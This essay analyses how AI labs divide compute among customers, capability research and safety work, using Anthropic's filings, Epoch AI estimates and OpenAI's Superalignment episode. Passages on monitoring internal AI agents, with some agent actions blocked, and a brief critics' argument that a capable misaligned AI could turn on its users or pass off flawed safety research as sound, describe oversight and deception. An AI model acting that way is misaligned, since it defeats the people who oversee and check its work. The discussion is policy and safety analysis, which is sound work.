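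It is weaker evidence that safety came last, because that depends on how other teams were treated. Suppose OpenAI's leaders refused 80 percent of the Superalignment team's flex requests. If they refused 80 percent of every team's requests, the team suffered from a general shortage, but if they refused only 30 percent of requests from teams building the next model, it was at a real disadvantage. Kahn's sources said that refusals were routine for their team, but his article gives no refusal rate for other teams. The most useful comparison would be with a team doing equally long-term research unrelated to safety.

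His article also doesn't show who used the refused chips instead. Leike blamed a focus on products, and some of the GPUs may have gone to serving ChatGPT's customers. Others may have gone to training new models. Altman and Brockman's stated preference for testing suggests that some may also have gone to other safety work.

One team's experience at OpenAI also can't show how much compute other labs, including Anthropic, give to safety. The case became famous partly because OpenAI had published a percentage that reporters could compare with what the team received. A lab that never promised its safety researchers any compute could give them even less without prompting reports of a broken pledge.

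## Does research get less as customer demand grows?

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold, and its spending on research compute rose faster than its spending on serving paying customers. This is evidence against the claim that customer traffic leaves research short of compute, at least over a year or more. But half-year accounts are too coarse to rule out brief shortages like the one OpenAI's executives described in spring 2025, when customer demand temporarily took chips away from researchers.

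### Anthropic's accounts

In its S-1, Anthropic reports its revenue, its total spending on compute and infrastructure, and its cost of revenue, which covers serving paying customers. Downing, writing for Tom's Hardware, used these figures to estimate how much of the remaining compute went to free users and how much to everything else.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
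| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 14 times |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8 times |
| Cost of revenue | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3 times |
| Paying customers' share of compute | at most 44% | at most 27% | |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | at least 1.20 | at least 5.93 | about 5 times |

The first three rows are Anthropic's own figures. The last row is Tom's Hardware's estimate, which implies that free users used up to about $0.11 billion of compute in the first half of 2025 and $0.64 billion a year later.

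The shares are upper limits because cost of revenue can include things other than compute, such as customer support, so they can fall even when the true shares don't. If 40 percent of cost of revenue had gone to things other than compute in 2025, and none in 2026, paying customers' share would have risen from about 26 percent to about 27 percent. That is unlikely because compute is by far the largest cost of serving an AI model, but the totals alone don't rule it out.

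The increase in the amount spent on research is much more certain. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute for all purposes in the first half of 2025, so its research compute can't have cost more than that. A year later it spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, two and a half times the earlier total.

That minimum depends on the estimate for free users' compute. Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs rose from $120 million to $3.2 billion, including a $2.7 billion increase in fees to partners, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). If Anthropic counts free users' compute as a marketing cost, that leaves about $500 million for free users and all other marketing. Tom's Hardware allowed more than that for free users alone, so its minimum for research looks cautious.

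Other sources support the remaining figures too. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) gives the same revenue for both periods and the same compute spending for 2026. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development expense for the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion. OnlyCFO calculated a gross margin of 55.5 percent after moving half of that expense into cost of revenue, which implies that cost of revenue was about $2.38 billion before the change.

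Anthropic's research and development expense is a poor measure of its research compute. The expense also covers salaries and other costs, which make it larger than the company's whole compute bill.

Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 agrees with the earlier one. CNN Chile reports compute and infrastructure costs of $18.81 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the first half leaves $9.86 billion for the third quarter, which matches the $9.9 billion in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Working back from the nine-month growth rate of 329 percent in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) also gives about $2.3 billion for the first half of 2025. These totals don't show how Anthropic split its compute after June.

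### How customers got a smaller share

Anthropic's cost of revenue fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 15 cents a year later. Because of that drop, the cost of serving paying customers rose only 2.3-fold while revenue grew fourteenfold. Total compute grew 3.8-fold, which left a larger share for everything else.

Anthropic says better AI models have made its technology faster and more efficient to develop and serve, Hindustan Times reports. Hardware and software have also improved across the industry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates in *Data Insights* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A lab whose capacity grew at those rates could serve four times as much agent traffic with a slightly smaller share of its chips.

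Cost of revenue as a share of revenue also depends on prices. If Anthropic sold the same tokens for twice the price, the share would halve without any improvement in efficiency, and price cuts would raise it. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices for new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. So outsiders can't work out from the fall to 15 cents how many chips Anthropic needed for a given amount of traffic.

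Share and amount can easily move in opposite directions when the fleet is growing. If total compute grows g times and the research share goes from s to s′, then

growth in research compute = g × s′ ÷ s

Anthropic's compute spending grew 3.8-fold in a year, so the share going to research and internal use could have fallen from about half to an eighth with spending on them staying roughly the same. A falling research share therefore doesn't by itself show that researchers had less to work with.

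Research spending also fell sharply as a share of revenue, even though the amount grew. Tom's Hardware's minimum figure for Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but it went from slightly more than the company's entire revenue to only 36 percent of it.

Anthropic's operating loss also shrank, from $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Revenue therefore went from covering about 36 percent of operating costs to about 96 percent. This supports the argument that customers pay for research, but it doesn't prove that research grew because of them. Anthropic also had investors' money, and it might have bought much of the same compute even with slower sales.

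Money from investors will make the link between customer demand and research compute harder to trace from now on. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, offers about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. If research compute jumps in 2027, some of the money for it may well come from investors rather than customers.

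Anthropic also seems to have given up a lot of revenue to keep its research going. In the first half of 2026, it brought in almost $7 for each dollar of its cost of revenue. If it had moved a tenth of the $5.93 billion to serving customers and earned the same return, it would have taken in another $4 billion. The additional customers would probably have paid less than the average, so the actual amount would be lower. But Anthropic says it had more demand than it could serve, and it still used most of its compute for other things, which is hard to explain if it always puts paying customers first.

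### Estimates for OpenAI and other developers

Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. Separately, it has broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last two columns are calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving | Serving's share | Revenue per dollar of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
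| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | $0.54 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | $0.66 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | $0.29 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | $0.14 |

Among these four, developers with more revenue per dollar of compute used a larger share of their compute to serve customers. This would fit with customers gradually crowding out research, but Anthropic took in $1.82 per dollar of compute in the first half of 2026 and used at most 27 percent of its compute to serve customers. The pattern across companies could arise simply because young labs build their first models before they have many customers, so it is weak evidence of what happens when an established lab grows.

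The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from documents the companies had to publish before selling shares in Hong Kong, so they are the most reliable in the table. But both companies are tiny by comparison. In nine months, MiniMax spent less than 3 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

Epoch's figures for Anthropic come from reports in The Information. Epoch counted the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training as research compute, and calculated serving costs from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue. The total of $6.8 billion is slightly low, since the Wall Street Journal article quoted by thezvi gives $7.3 billion from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus. Still, serving's 40 percent share for all of 2025 falls between its shares for the first half of 2025 (44 percent) and the first half of 2026 (27 percent).

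The OpenAI estimate is less certain. It is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the final quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. Without that adjustment, the share spent on serving customers would be 31 percent instead of 26.

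The $1.8 billion also probably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts all the revenue from cloud companies' sales of its models and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20 percent of such revenue and didn't pay for the compute. Two labs with the same traffic could therefore report quite different shares of compute spending for serving customers.

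Epoch also found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and much less to the final training runs that produced its released models. The largest of these runs, for GPT-4.5, used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the top of every range, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion. If the same is true today, a lab could take many chips from its researchers during a surge in demand without stopping its next big model.

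For later years, the reported totals for OpenAI suggest that its compute spending grew, but they don't show how it was divided between research and customers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites audited OpenAI accounts, made public through the journalist Ed Zitron, that show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion for 2025, with close to half of the costs going to Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025.

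OpenAI's spending on research compute probably rose in 2025 too, though by an unknown amount. If it had stayed at $5 billion, serving users would have taken the other $12 billion, which is almost seven times as much as the year before and more than 90 percent of the company's revenue. That isn't impossible, because OpenAI has an enormous number of free users.

### What spending on compute can't show

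A dollar doesn't always buy the same number of chip-hours. About half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter went on expensive short-term capacity. If that capacity cost twice as much per chip-hour as the rest, the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent that quarter bought as much compute as $7.4 billion would have at long-term contract prices. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute soon, according to The Tribune, so its spending will probably keep growing faster than its supply of chips.

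Differences in chip prices can also make a lab's split of spending differ from its split of chip-hours. If serving customers takes 27 percent of the money and runs entirely on chips that cost twice as much per hour as the researchers' chips, it gets only about 16 percent of the chip-hours. If the researchers have the expensive chips instead, serving gets about 43 percent. Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool, so its accountants have to choose how to divide the cost, and outsiders don't know how they do it.

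However, higher prices probably don't account for all the growth in Anthropic's research spending. Unless the average price per chip-hour across its whole fleet rose to at least two and a half times its level a year earlier, its research got more chip-hours. Its long contracts make such an increase unlikely, and newer chips do more work per hour.

The $5.93 billion estimate for research also includes employees' own use of Anthropic's models. If that use took a third of all compute in the first half of 2026, a share that Rao's interviewer suggested but Rao didn't confirm, about $3 billion would be left for training and experiments. This is still more than Anthropic's total compute spending a year earlier. Because employee use counts as research, a lab could double its reported research compute by giving every employee an AI assistant, without running more experiments.

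The opposite problem arises at companies that leave the cost of serving free users out of cost of revenue. An estimate that treats all other compute spending as research will then include that cost. At Anthropic, this adds at most around $0.6 billion to the research estimate for the first half of 2026. At a lab with hundreds of millions of free users, growth in free use could look like growth in research.

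Some of the compute that serves customers can't move to researchers. Epoch notes that a developer may not control the machines its cloud partners use to run its models. Anthropic made 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through cloud marketplaces, according to Hindustan Times. Where the cloud company controls the machines, a fall in demand wouldn't free them for research, and a jump might not take chips from researchers.

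Serving customers took an average of 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, but that share may have risen during the period. Revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which leaves about $3.35 billion of the half-year total for the first. If serving cost the same per dollar of revenue in both quarters, its share of compute spending rose from about 21 percent to 30 percent. The amount left for other uses would also have risen, from about $2.7 billion to $3.9 billion.

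If a brief surge in demand after a popular launch takes 30 percent of researchers' chips for three weeks, research loses only 3.5 percent of its compute over the half-year. Researchers would certainly notice the loss at the time, but nobody could find it in the accounts when research spending is growing several times over.

It is just as hard to tell whether research loses chips in weeks when customers get poor service. UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* (2026), an investor newsletter, counts five major outages at Anthropic in March 2026. Anthropic's accounts for that half-year show that it kept spending on research, but not whether researchers also gave up chips in March.

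### Why researchers can have more chips and still be refused

Researchers can receive much more compute than before and still have more of their requests turned down if their requests grow even faster. This would happen if, to use invented numbers, research compute grew fivefold in a year while requests grew eightfold.

| Invented example, units of compute | Last year | This year |
| --- | --- | --- |
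| Researchers request | 120 | 960 |
| Researchers receive | 100 | 500 |
| Researchers are refused | 20 (17%) | 460 (48%) |

A lab's finance chief could truthfully report that research compute had grown fivefold in a year when researchers found it much harder to get chips. This could happen even if no chips had moved from research to serving customers.

Requests for compute grow partly because labs hire more people. Anthropic's headcount rose by about 170 percent in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express. Its compute spending in the third quarter was 4.8 times that of a year earlier, so spending per employee rose to about 1.8 times its earlier level. AI systems that write code also increase demand, since a researcher who once needed two weeks to program an experiment may now have several ready within a day.

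The experiments also get larger. In Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If the compute needed for an experiment to be informative about the next model also grows fourfold, a researcher with 1.8 times as much compute as last year can run fewer than half as many such experiments.

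A research department's compute can also grow without every researcher getting more. If research compute grows from 100 units to 500, and the main training run's use grows from 40 to 450, everyone else's compute falls from 60 units to 50. The researchers who left Google described something close to this, so their complaints are compatible with rapid growth in Google's research compute. Anthropic's researchers could have similar complaints even though the company's total is growing.

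The two sides also make different comparisons. People who say research is growing compare its compute this year with last year's, while people who say customers take chips from research compare what researchers have today with what they would have if customer demand were lower. When the number of chips is fixed and all of them are in use, moving a chip from research to serving customers leaves research with less, even if its compute has grown over the past year.

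Over longer periods the fleet can grow because customers are paying. Write D for customer demand, C(D) for the compute a lab can afford at that level of demand, and S(D) for what serving takes. Then

research compute = C(D) − S(D)

In any given month, total compute is fixed, so if serving customers takes more, research gets less. Over a year or two, research gains if additional demand brings in more compute than it uses. Between the two half-years, Anthropic's total compute spending rose by $6.6 billion, while its cost of revenue rose by less than $1.4 billion. This is what we would expect if customer demand pays for research, but data from two half-years at one company aren't enough to tell how much of the $6.6 billion that demand made possible.

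### Records that would decide the dispute

Weekly chip-hours for each use, together with the limits on customers, would be the best evidence of who absorbs a brief shortage. If research chip-hours drop when traffic jumps, while customers' limits stay the same, researchers are absorbing it. If the lab tightens limits or lets queues grow while research chip-hours stay the same, customers are absorbing it. OpenAI did some of both in March 2025, so which group absorbed more depends on the quantities, which it hasn't published.

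Another test is what a lab does when it suddenly gets a large block of chips, as Anthropic did from SpaceX in 2026. If it raises customers' limits immediately while researchers wait, that suggests customer traffic comes first, but if it gives the chips to training while customers are still hitting their limits, it is putting research first. The test works only if the chips are suitable for both training and serving customers.

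If serving customers takes compute away from research, research chip-hours should grow slowly over several years, or even fall, at the labs where traffic grows fastest. They should grow quickly at those labs if customer revenue pays for research, and a lab that loses customers should have to cut research a year or two later unless investors provide the money. There is hardly any evidence so far on what happens when a lab loses customers, because the big labs' revenue has kept rising.

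Researchers' complaints about compute would be more informative alongside a record of which requests were made and refused. If an executive refuses an experiment because a bigger training run needs the chips, the compute still goes to research. If refusals rise in weeks when customer traffic surges and fall when it drops, customer demand is the more likely cause.

Anthropic's third quarter offers a test of this kind. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent, but compute spending grew by about 76 percent, up from 67 percent the quarter before. Expensive short-term chips account for some of the increase. The cost of revenue for that quarter would show how much of the rest went to serving paying customers. If serving them cost as much per dollar of revenue as it did in the first half, it would have taken about $2.5 billion, or 25 percent of compute spending. A much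 higher figure would suggest that customers had begun to take a larger share of compute as revenue growth slowed.

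## How much compute does safety research get, and would more help?

Anthropic's S-1 doesn't separate spending on safety research from spending on other research, and both draw on the same pool of chips. In September 2026 the company published a first measure of safety's share of its research compute. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, Soni reported in the Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12 percent.

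Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind seems to have published a comparable figure. The closest figure for OpenAI is the 1 to 2 percent of company compute that its Superalignment team reportedly got, but that covers one team rather than all safety work.

### What the 6 percent measures

The sample ran from July 13 to 20. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work included alignment, evaluation tests and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Anthropic called the figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability (what models can do) equally, it counted that work as capability.

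The two percentages are shares of different totals, but Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes them as a range, with 6 to 12 percent of computing resources going toward "safety monitoring". Infobae's examples of safety work also don't include monitoring.

Together, they also put a limit on how much compute AI-run research used. Let a be the fraction of research compute that went to research carried out by AI, and h the safety share of all other research. Then

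0.12 × a + h × (1 − a) = 0.06

Since h can't be negative, AI-run research used at most half of Anthropic's research compute. If it used a quarter, safety got 4 percent of the rest. (Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August, but that is a share of the work, not of the chips.)

The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic steers its AI agents toward safety. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute. People manage a training run that uses 50 units, and the other 50 go to small experiments, including 6 units for safety. If agents run a typical selection of the small experiments, 12 percent of their compute goes to safety, compared with 6 percent for the whole lab, because they have no part in the big run.

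The 6 percent must be converted to a share of all compute before it can be compared with OpenAI's figures. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took about 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about 4 percent of the total. This estimate is rough, because the sample week fell just after the half-year ended and a share of spending can differ from a share of chip-hours. The 66 percent also includes employees' use of models for work that Anthropic may not class as AI research. If AI research took only a third of all compute, safety's share would be 2 percent.

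Even a small share of a lab's compute costs a lot of money. Anthropic's compute cost about $750 million a week in the third quarter, so 4 percent would be $30 million a week, four times what OpenAI gave in total to the UK's independent alignment fund.

A single week is a poor sample, though. Suppose safety takes 4 percent of research compute in most weeks but 12 percent in the week before a launch, when staff test the finished model. With a launch every eight weeks, the average is 5 percent, but measuring any one week would give either 4 or 12. Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly and to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Until those evaluators begin monitoring, the 6 percent figure is self-reported.

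### What counts as safety compute

Before releasing a model, a lab runs it through thousands of test cases to see whether it behaves badly or could help someone do harm. Anthropic counts these evaluations as safety work. But a test of whether a model can break into a computer system also measures how good it is at programming, and researchers can use the result to improve the model.

Training is harder to classify, because a lab often makes a model safer and more useful in the same run. Suppose a lab trains a coding agent for 10 million chip-hours, and 5 percent of the tasks reward it for asking before it deletes files. The lab could count 500,000 chip-hours as safety work. But customers also want an agent that asks before deleting their files, so the lab could just as reasonably count those hours as product development. Under Anthropic's rule for ties, they would be product development.

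Proposals to limit capability research would define safety work even more narrowly. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count compute as capabilities compute if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities than let real capability work escape the limit. They expect companies to relabel their projects if a limit depends on the label, and they suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if it proves too hard to judge what qualifies.

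That caution makes sense for a limit on capabilities, but it produces a poor estimate of safety compute because every doubtful case counts as capabilities work. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, Anthropic's safety share would probably be below 6 percent, since work that mostly helped safety but also improved the model a little would no longer count as safety work.

Counting safeguards on customer traffic can push the number up instead. Labs run classifiers, models that check customers' requests for misuse. This work is part of serving customers, so a lab may not include it in research compute. Dean and Larsen give classifiers their own category. In their example disclosure, which uses invented numbers, classifiers take 4 percent of all compute, and research with little or no effect on capabilities takes another 4 percent. Counting both as safety gives 8 percent, double the figure for the research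 alone.

Monitoring a lab's own AI agents can take even more compute. At OpenAI, monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute a job uses, so it makes up about 17 percent of the job's total. A lab that monitored all its research at that rate, and counted the monitoring as safety, could report a 17 percent safety share without running any alignment experiments.

Anthropic monitors its agents on a large scale too. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and the company screened every action before an agent carried it out. Soni reports that the company blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second monitor checks records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand for further analysis, according to Infobae. If the 6 percent includes any of this screening, less of that share went to research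 on making future models safe.

Dean and Larsen propose that a company log every job in GPU-hours, along with details such as its owner, the type of chip and the data it used. The company would convert usage on different chips to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and sort the jobs into categories using both AI and human judgment. An outside auditor would then check the result. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it classed as non-capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

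They think extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error is tolerable when measuring capability research, which takes about two-thirds of the total in their example. But it is larger than Anthropic's entire safety research share by the estimate above, so an audit good enough to verify a slowdown may be useless for checking whether safety researchers got the compute they were promised.

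Counting publications avoids the accounting problem, but it measures research output rather than compute. *how much of ai labs research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. An AI model estimated the probability that each work was about safety from its title. A paper that needed a laptop counts as much as one that needed thousands of chips. Labs may also publish safety research more freely than discoveries that would help their rivals, which would make safety look like a larger part of their work than it is.

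### Why more chips might not produce more safety

Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. For example, a researcher may spend a month designing a test for dishonesty and then need one day of chip time to run it, so doubling the number of chips would save half a day.

Anthropic's safety researchers may not be especially short of chips. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi. If 300 of them worked on safety (an invented number), $30 million of chip time a week would come to $100,000 each. That would pay for many small experiments, although a few large projects could use most of it and leave little for everyone else.

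Research needs both labor and compute, and a shortage of either makes the other less useful. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe how they combine:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If a lab doubles its compute but keeps the same researchers, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.45, or 37 percent. To double progress with compute alone, it would need almost five times as much.

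The table applies the formula to a lab that starts with 6 percent of its research compute in safety and moves chips from capability research to safety without moving any people. The formula describes AI research in general, and safety research may depend less on chips, so the middle column replaces the 0.45 with an invented 0.2 for safety.

| New safety share of research compute | Safety progress, exponent 0.45 | Safety progress, exponent 0.2 | Capability progress, exponent 0.45 |
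| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | up 37% | up 15% | down 3% |
| 20% | up 72% | up 27% | down 7% |
| 50% | up 160% | up 53% | down 25% |

Even if chips matter much less for safety research, the lab can speed it up noticeably while slowing capability research only a little, because safety starts with so little compute. Moving six percentage points of the lab's compute to safety doubles safety's share but takes only about 6 percent of the compute from everything else.

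The formula assumes that researchers always have something worthwhile to run on the new chips. If they don't, they may repeat old tests or run experiments they had already rejected, and safety's share of compute will rise with little added progress. A promised percentage can encourage this, because outsiders can check whether the chips were busy much more easily than whether anyone learned anything. The Superalignment team had the opposite problem, because it had ambitious ideas but couldn't get the compute to test them. More chips would help a team like that, but a team that already has idle chips needs more people.

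### Six weeks without a training run

A lab can also give safety researchers more time. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). No particular incident prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

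The delay is a real sacrifice because, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is also somewhat surprising, because thezvi had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did.

But safety's share of compute would be a bad measure of what Anthropic gave up. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute, of which safety gets 6 and the next pretraining run would take 40. If the lab postpones the run and uses those 40 units to serve customers, research compute falls to 60 units and safety's share rises from 6 to 10 percent, though safety researchers still have the same 6 units. If the lab instead uses the 40 units for other capability experiments, safety's share stays at 6 percent, even though the delay may have given safety researchers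 six weeks they badly needed.

Anthropic may also have increased the number of people working on safety. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wrote that Amodei's essay also describes moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Labor has a larger exponent than compute in Greenblatt's formula, so doubling the number of safety researchers alone would raise progress by 46 percent, compared with 37 percent for doubling the chips alone. This assumes the new researchers are as good at safety research as the existing ones, which is unlikely in their first few weeks.

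### Experiments that need a frontier model

Some safety questions take a lot of compute to answer, however many researchers a lab has. Suppose researchers suspect that a model becomes more honest if they remove certain texts from its training data. To test this properly, they have to train two models on data that differs only in those texts. They can start with small models, but a small model may be too weak to deceive anyone, and then they can't learn from the comparison whether removing the texts would make a large model more honest.

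Repeating the experiment at full scale could use up a safety budget for months. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's final training run imply a cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. At $30 million a week, that equals four to 40 weeks of all the compute Anthropic gives to safety research. Frontier runs have probably become more expensive since. A 6 percent share may therefore be plenty for hundreds of small experiments but far too little for one full-scale training run.

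A lab is more likely to remove the texts from the model it was going to train anyway. That takes almost no extra compute, and the compute still counts as capability research. But without a second model for comparison, researchers can't tell whether removing the texts had an effect. Safety researchers in this position need a say in how the lab designs its main training run more than they need more compute of their own.

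Other safety work requires access to a frontier model but doesn't involve training one. Interpretability researchers can study a finished model's internals with far fewer chips than it took to train, and evaluators only have to run it. For them the obstacle may be getting the newest model early enough. If they get it a week before launch, they can't finish a month of tests, however much compute they have.

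### When chips can replace researchers

The argument that people are the bottleneck gets weaker as AI takes over more of the researchers' work. A lab can then use extra compute to get more research done, by running more copies of a model that designs and carries out experiments. OpenAI's Superalignment plan depended on this, which was one reason the team wanted so much compute.

Greenblatt's formula shows how much it could matter. Suppose AI does all the research labor, and the amount of labor is proportional to the compute A that runs the AI researchers. With E for the compute that runs their experiments,

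progress ∝ A^0.55 × E^0.45

With a fixed number of researchers, doubling the compute raises progress by only 37 percent if people do all the labor, and by about 54 percent if AI does a quarter of it. If AI does all the labor, doubling the compute doubles progress. So the case for giving safety research more compute gets stronger as AI becomes able to do more of the work.

AI systems have improved quickly at some of those tasks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, their scores rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude led 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development in March 2026 and 26 percent in August, on a scale that Epoch AI developed. Anthropic said Claude wasn't working fully autonomously on any of it.

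This evidence comes mostly from tasks with a clear measure of success. A model reproducing a paper can compare its results with the published numbers, and one speeding up a training program can time the program. Alignment research often lacks such a check. If an agent reports that a model is honest, the model may be honest, or the agent's test for lying may be weak. Anthropic's 12 percent figure shows that agents already do some safety research, but it doesn't measure the quality of that research.

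More AI labor can also make chips scarcer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below 50 percent, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and those chips cause part of the acceleration. If he is right, a safety team that gets AI assistants but no more compute will soon have far more experiments ready than it can run.

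Compute for automated safety research can be useful even when the AI is too weak to solve alignment. Such an AI can search for inputs that make a model misbehave, for example, and people can verify what it finds by trying those inputs themselves. Some critics believe the compute is wasted because an AI smart enough to solve alignment would be smart enough to turn on the people using it, while a weaker one couldn't solve the problem. Their argument is stronger for work that people can't verify, because a capable but misaligned AI could produce flawed research that looks sound.

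Verification may therefore limit how much compute a safety team can use well. Suppose the team's reviewers can properly check 20 results a week and its agents produce 10. If the lab doubles the agents' compute, the team gets twice as many results it can rely on. If the lab doubles it again, the agents produce 40 results a week and 20 go unchecked. The lab can hire more reviewers. It can also use some of the chips for models that help people review, but then someone has to find out whether those models can be trusted.

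## Should the split be left to executives?

In September 2026, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that AI companies could safely pace AI development on their own. Dario Amodei called for government regulation, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said labs should rely on independent evaluators and advisers, Ghaffary reports. They were arguing about how fast to build more capable models. That pace depends heavily on how much compute a lab gives to capability research, so they were also disagreeing about who should control the split.

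### The case for discretion

Customer demand can change faster than a regulator can respond. During the image launch of March 2025, OpenAI had to decide within days whose chips to use. A rule that fixed the use of nearly the whole fleet would have left it little room to reassign them. One plan in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is close to such a rule, since the US government would require frontier labs to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. A rule that reserved 5 percent for safety and left the rest alone would hardly interfere during a surge.

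Executives also know things that outsiders would struggle to learn, such as which experiments look promising and whether the safety team has enough people to use more chips. They can adjust the split as they learn more, which a fixed percentage doesn't allow. The AI Futures Project concedes that most of the extra time from its percentages would come while AI systems are still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and the systems can help more with alignment. To achieve this, it would prefer a legal limit on each company's risk, as estimated by independent assessors, and doesn't propose leaving the timing to executives.

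Publishing the split could help rivals. Suppose a lab runs the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, and its reports show capability research rising from 40 to 60 percent of compute within two weeks. A competitor could guess that a training run on about 100,000 chips has begun and plan its own launch around it. The lab could delay publication by three months, or show current figures only to an auditor, but then the public would learn late if the lab broke a promise about its compute.

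Governments have the same problem when they verify treaties. In 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that inspections gave each side assurance but also a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

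A quota also gives executives a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work. The AI Futures Project proposes making labs publish the code and results of everything they run on the reserved compute, with limited exceptions. A lab that used this compute to improve its own models would then be funding research that every competitor could use. Auditors would mostly have to check that the lab had published the work, which is much easier than judging the work's purpose.

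But a lab that has to publish its code won't want to use its best production methods in safety experiments, so researchers may learn less about its real models. The project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, which is low enough to be tolerable even if labs misuse all of it, and raising it only if it produces useful safety research.

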